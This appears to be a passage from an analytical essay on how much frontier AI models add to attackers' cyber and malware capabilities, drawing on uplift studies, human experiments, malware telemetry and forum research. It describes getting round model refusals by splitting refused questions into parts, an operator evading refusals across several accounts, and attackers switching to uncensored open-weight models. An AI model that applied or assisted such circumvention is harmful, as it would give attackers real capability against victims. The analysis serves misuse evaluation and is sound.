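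*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead uses what the same person could do with conventional tools as its baseline. OpenAI's comparison with public sources is closer to this baseline. A strong model adds less to what an attacker can do if the attacker already has a free, unrestricted model rather than only a search engine.

Brown and colleagues measured uplift on their 50 hard multiple-choice biology questions. Their weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, is a small model that anyone can download, and it did about as well as random guessing, which would be 25% with four options. The attacker got 45% right by splitting up the questions and putting the parts to GPT-5, or 51% after the researchers improved the splitting. That is an uplift of roughly 20 to 26 percentage points. The gain over asking GPT-5 directly was almost 50 points, but this overstates the uplift because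 GPT-5 refused nearly all the direct questions, and an attacker could have done better by guessing.

The questions were also unusually hard. Brown and colleagues had 1,227 candidates that strong models agreed on and a safety-trained model refused, and kept only the roughly one in twenty that the weak models got wrong in at least four of five attempts. So the weak models could often answer the other refused questions without help. If malware is similar, the October operator would have gained little from ChatGPT on simple tasks such as generating passwords and more on the difficult Windows code.

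They also repeated the test with attackers who had much better models of their own.

| Attacker's own model | Score alone | Score with split questions put to GPT-5 | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | About 25% (chance) | 45–51% | About 20–26 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 10 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 0 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 37 points |

Llama scored low on its own partly because it refused some requests, so it isn't a good stand-in for an unrestricted model. Of the two larger Qwen models, GPT-5 added 10 points to one and nothing to the other, with a margin of error of 5 or 6 points. Google's Gemini 2.5 added more, 20 and 12 points. An attacker with a good model of their own may therefore gain little from a leading one, depending on which one they use.

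Like the detection scores, these results are only a rough guide to malware. Brown and colleagues found a smaller uplift on their 15 cybersecurity questions than on the biology ones, which they attributed partly to the models refusing fewer of the cybersecurity questions in the first place.

In the experiment, GPT-4.1 was willing to answer an easier set of questions directly, and splitting them up produced worse results than simply asking. A refusal that an attacker gets around by splitting the question may therefore still leave them with a worse answer than they would have got from a model that never refused. The October operator probably lost less this way, because software naturally comes in parts and an experienced programmer would split the task and combine the answers better than the weak model used in the experiment.

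### Four kinds of gain

A model can give a malware developer new capabilities, speed up the work, make the code more reliable, or reduce the skill required. OpenAI's finding is about new capabilities and doesn't settle whether the operator gained any of the other three benefits.

The operator probably gained speed and reliability. OpenAI described working code and repeated debugging. Public code is of limited use when it fails on a particular version of Windows, but a model can suggest a fix based on the error. Nobody outside the operation knows how long the work would have taken without ChatGPT, though, and some of the debugging may have gone into fixing the model's own mistakes. *Dark AI*, a study by the security company BI.ZONE of what attackers want from AI, found that code from models tricked into ignoring their rules usually contains errors and doesn't run, though skilled people could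 combine the fragments into something that worked.

It is harder to tell whether the model made up for a lack of skill. OpenAI wrote that many prompts "required deep Windows-platform knowledge". This most naturally means that the operator needed this knowledge to write them, and so was already skilled. The operator also had to choose which parts to ask for, notice when one was wrong and fit them together. But OpenAI may have meant that answering the prompts took deep knowledge, in which case ChatGPT could have supplied knowledge the operator lacked. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, which would probably settle the question.

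If the operator was skilled, the case would fit what Hughes and colleagues found on cybercrime forums. They analysed by hand 3,203 of about 98,000 threads that mentioned AI, posted between November 2022 and December 2025. Criminals mostly used AI for general programming, where it replaced copying code from elsewhere, checking for errors and consulting cheat sheets. Most of those who benefited could already program. Beginners got little from AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts.

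Forum posts are imperfect evidence, because people who have found a profitable use for AI have reason to keep quiet about it. The study also left out organised crime groups and government hackers. It is still better evidence about typical criminals than a few cases that AI companies chose to publish.

### Experiments with people

Two experiments compared people attempting cyberattacks with and without AI. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied 38 novices who made 101 attempts at eight simple attack tasks. Some attempts used code written by models from mid-2025, and the others relied on the internet alone. With the code, participants got 0.88 of a step further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71).

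This gain was measured against public sources, the same baseline that OpenAI used, so a novice may get further with a model even if everything it offers is available elsewhere. Weaker participants seemed to benefit most. Among people who completed tasks both with and without the model, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers on average. Some of that may be chance, since people who do badly once tend to do better the next time. A second analysis, which compared results task by task, was not statistically significant.

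Che and colleagues also split the eight tasks into steps and gave the steps to ten models, which rarely refused. The same models recognised safety concerns when the researchers asked about them separately.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment, which the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND, a research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave 157 people a series of hacking challenges. Half could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5. Nearly everyone failed the harder challenges, with or without AI, and the differences in completion rates between the two groups were generally not statistically significant.

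On the easiest challenge, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. None of these differences was statistically significant. An 18-point gain would matter a great deal if it were real, but the experiment was too small to determine whether it was.

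Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups, which slowed them down. Aguirre and colleagues thus observed in people the kind of hindrance that Brown and colleagues' results suggest.

Neither experiment tested someone like the October operator, who was apparently experienced and was building malware over many conversations. The technical participants in the RAND study are the closest match, and they gained less than the novices. But their challenges involved breaking into computers, and a model could be more useful for writing and debugging a long program than for that.

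### AI-linked malware on real computers

For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 of them, or 3%, had appeared on computers running the company's endpoint protection software. If AI were helping malware developers a lot, more AI-assisted malware might be turning up on victims' computers.

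The samples' connection to AI was often loose. They came from Palo Alto's own analysis system, VirusTotal and published research. Some used a model while running, and others contained code that a model had written. Unit 42 also counted malware whose only link to AI was a brand name used as bait, such as a program that secretly mined cryptocurrency and had "ChatGPT" in its file name. Most of the samples that never reached a customer were researchers' demonstrations, tests of companies' defences or malware that used an AI name as bait.

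Not even all of the 12 are AI-written malware. Seven were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several researchers think a model partly wrote. Unit 42 included another only because it arrived alongside AI-branded bait.

The 3% is therefore the share of known AI-linked samples that turned up among one company's customers, in records from December 2024 to June 2025. It doesn't show how much malware was written with AI or how well such malware works. Unit 42 also reported no equivalent figure for ordinary malware. Many ordinary samples in public collections may never reach these customers either, so the 3% doesn't show whether AI-linked samples turned up less often than others.

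A program like the October operator's could easily be missing from the count. The records end before OpenAI published the case, and malware built from parts that ChatGPT wrote may contain no sign of their origin. Palo Alto's customers are also mostly organisations that pay for protection, while credential stealers infect many home computers.

Unit 42 saw signs that AI had sped up FunkSec's development, because the seven versions appeared within six days. This is weak evidence, since a programmer can produce several versions in a day without AI. Unit 42 also found that existing defences caught all 12 samples by the same means that catch other malware. This finding is more useful, because writing malware faster doesn't necessarily let a developer steal more with it.

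### Open-weight substitutes

The operator might have managed without ChatGPT by using an open-weight model, which people can download and run themselves. Users can remove such a model's refusals, and no company monitors their requests. Criminals increasingly prefer uncensored models, according to ReliaQuest (2026), a security company that follows their forums. They regard these models as less capable than the leading ones but more predictable, because refusals are less likely to interrupt the work. One forum user wrote that even the smartest model was useless to them unless they could get around its restrictions.

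ReliaQuest, which sells cyber defences, gave no figures in its announcement for the shift to open-weight models. Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, found that criminals had mostly adopted mainstream products. In BI.ZONE's study, uncensored models accounted for 22% of posts, though posts show interest and not necessarily use. Criminals can clearly use open-weight models, but it is unclear how many have switched to them.

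In tests of fraud, AISI, the institute that commissioned the RAND experiment, found that uncensored open-weight models gave noticeably more assistance than models with safety training, though the overall benefit to a fraudster was still limited. In the Talos logs, at least one attacker working on malware switched to an unrestricted model after a refusal and completed the task.

OpenAI's refusals may have hindered the operator little, and its help may have added little, because substitutes were available for both what ChatGPT refused to provide and what it provided. But the operator kept using ChatGPT, through several accounts and despite having to work around refusals, which suggests that it was better or more convenient than the alternatives the operator knew of. Brown and colleagues point out that even an attacker with a copy of the same model can gain from a company's service, because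 the company may run the model much faster or connect it to better tools.

### Changes since 2025

The operator used models from 2025, and much of the evidence above concerns models of about the same age. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes how the RAND team retried the same hacking challenges with models available in April 2026. The researchers used Claude Code, which can run commands itself, and gave it simple instructions that showed no real knowledge of hacking. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. In the earlier experiment, people had up to eight hours and a chatbot from 2025, and almost none of them completed the harder challenges.

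Part of the improvement came from using an agent instead of a chatbot, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better models. Either way, a novice today can use tools that the participants in 2025 didn't have. The challenges also had no defenders trying to stop the attack, which makes them easier than breaking into a well-run company. But the results show how quickly a finding about skill can go out of date. The October operator apparently needed to know Windows well and had to put the parts together. Someone starting the same project now could leave much more of that work to an agent, if it didn't refuse.

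Stronger models may not increase misuse uplift, because the alternatives are improving too. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that by July 2026, open-weight models were approaching the hacking abilities of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In Brown and colleagues' formula, that raises r_weak along with r_attack. ChatGPT's advantage over an open-weight model could therefore shrink even as attackers using either become much more capable.
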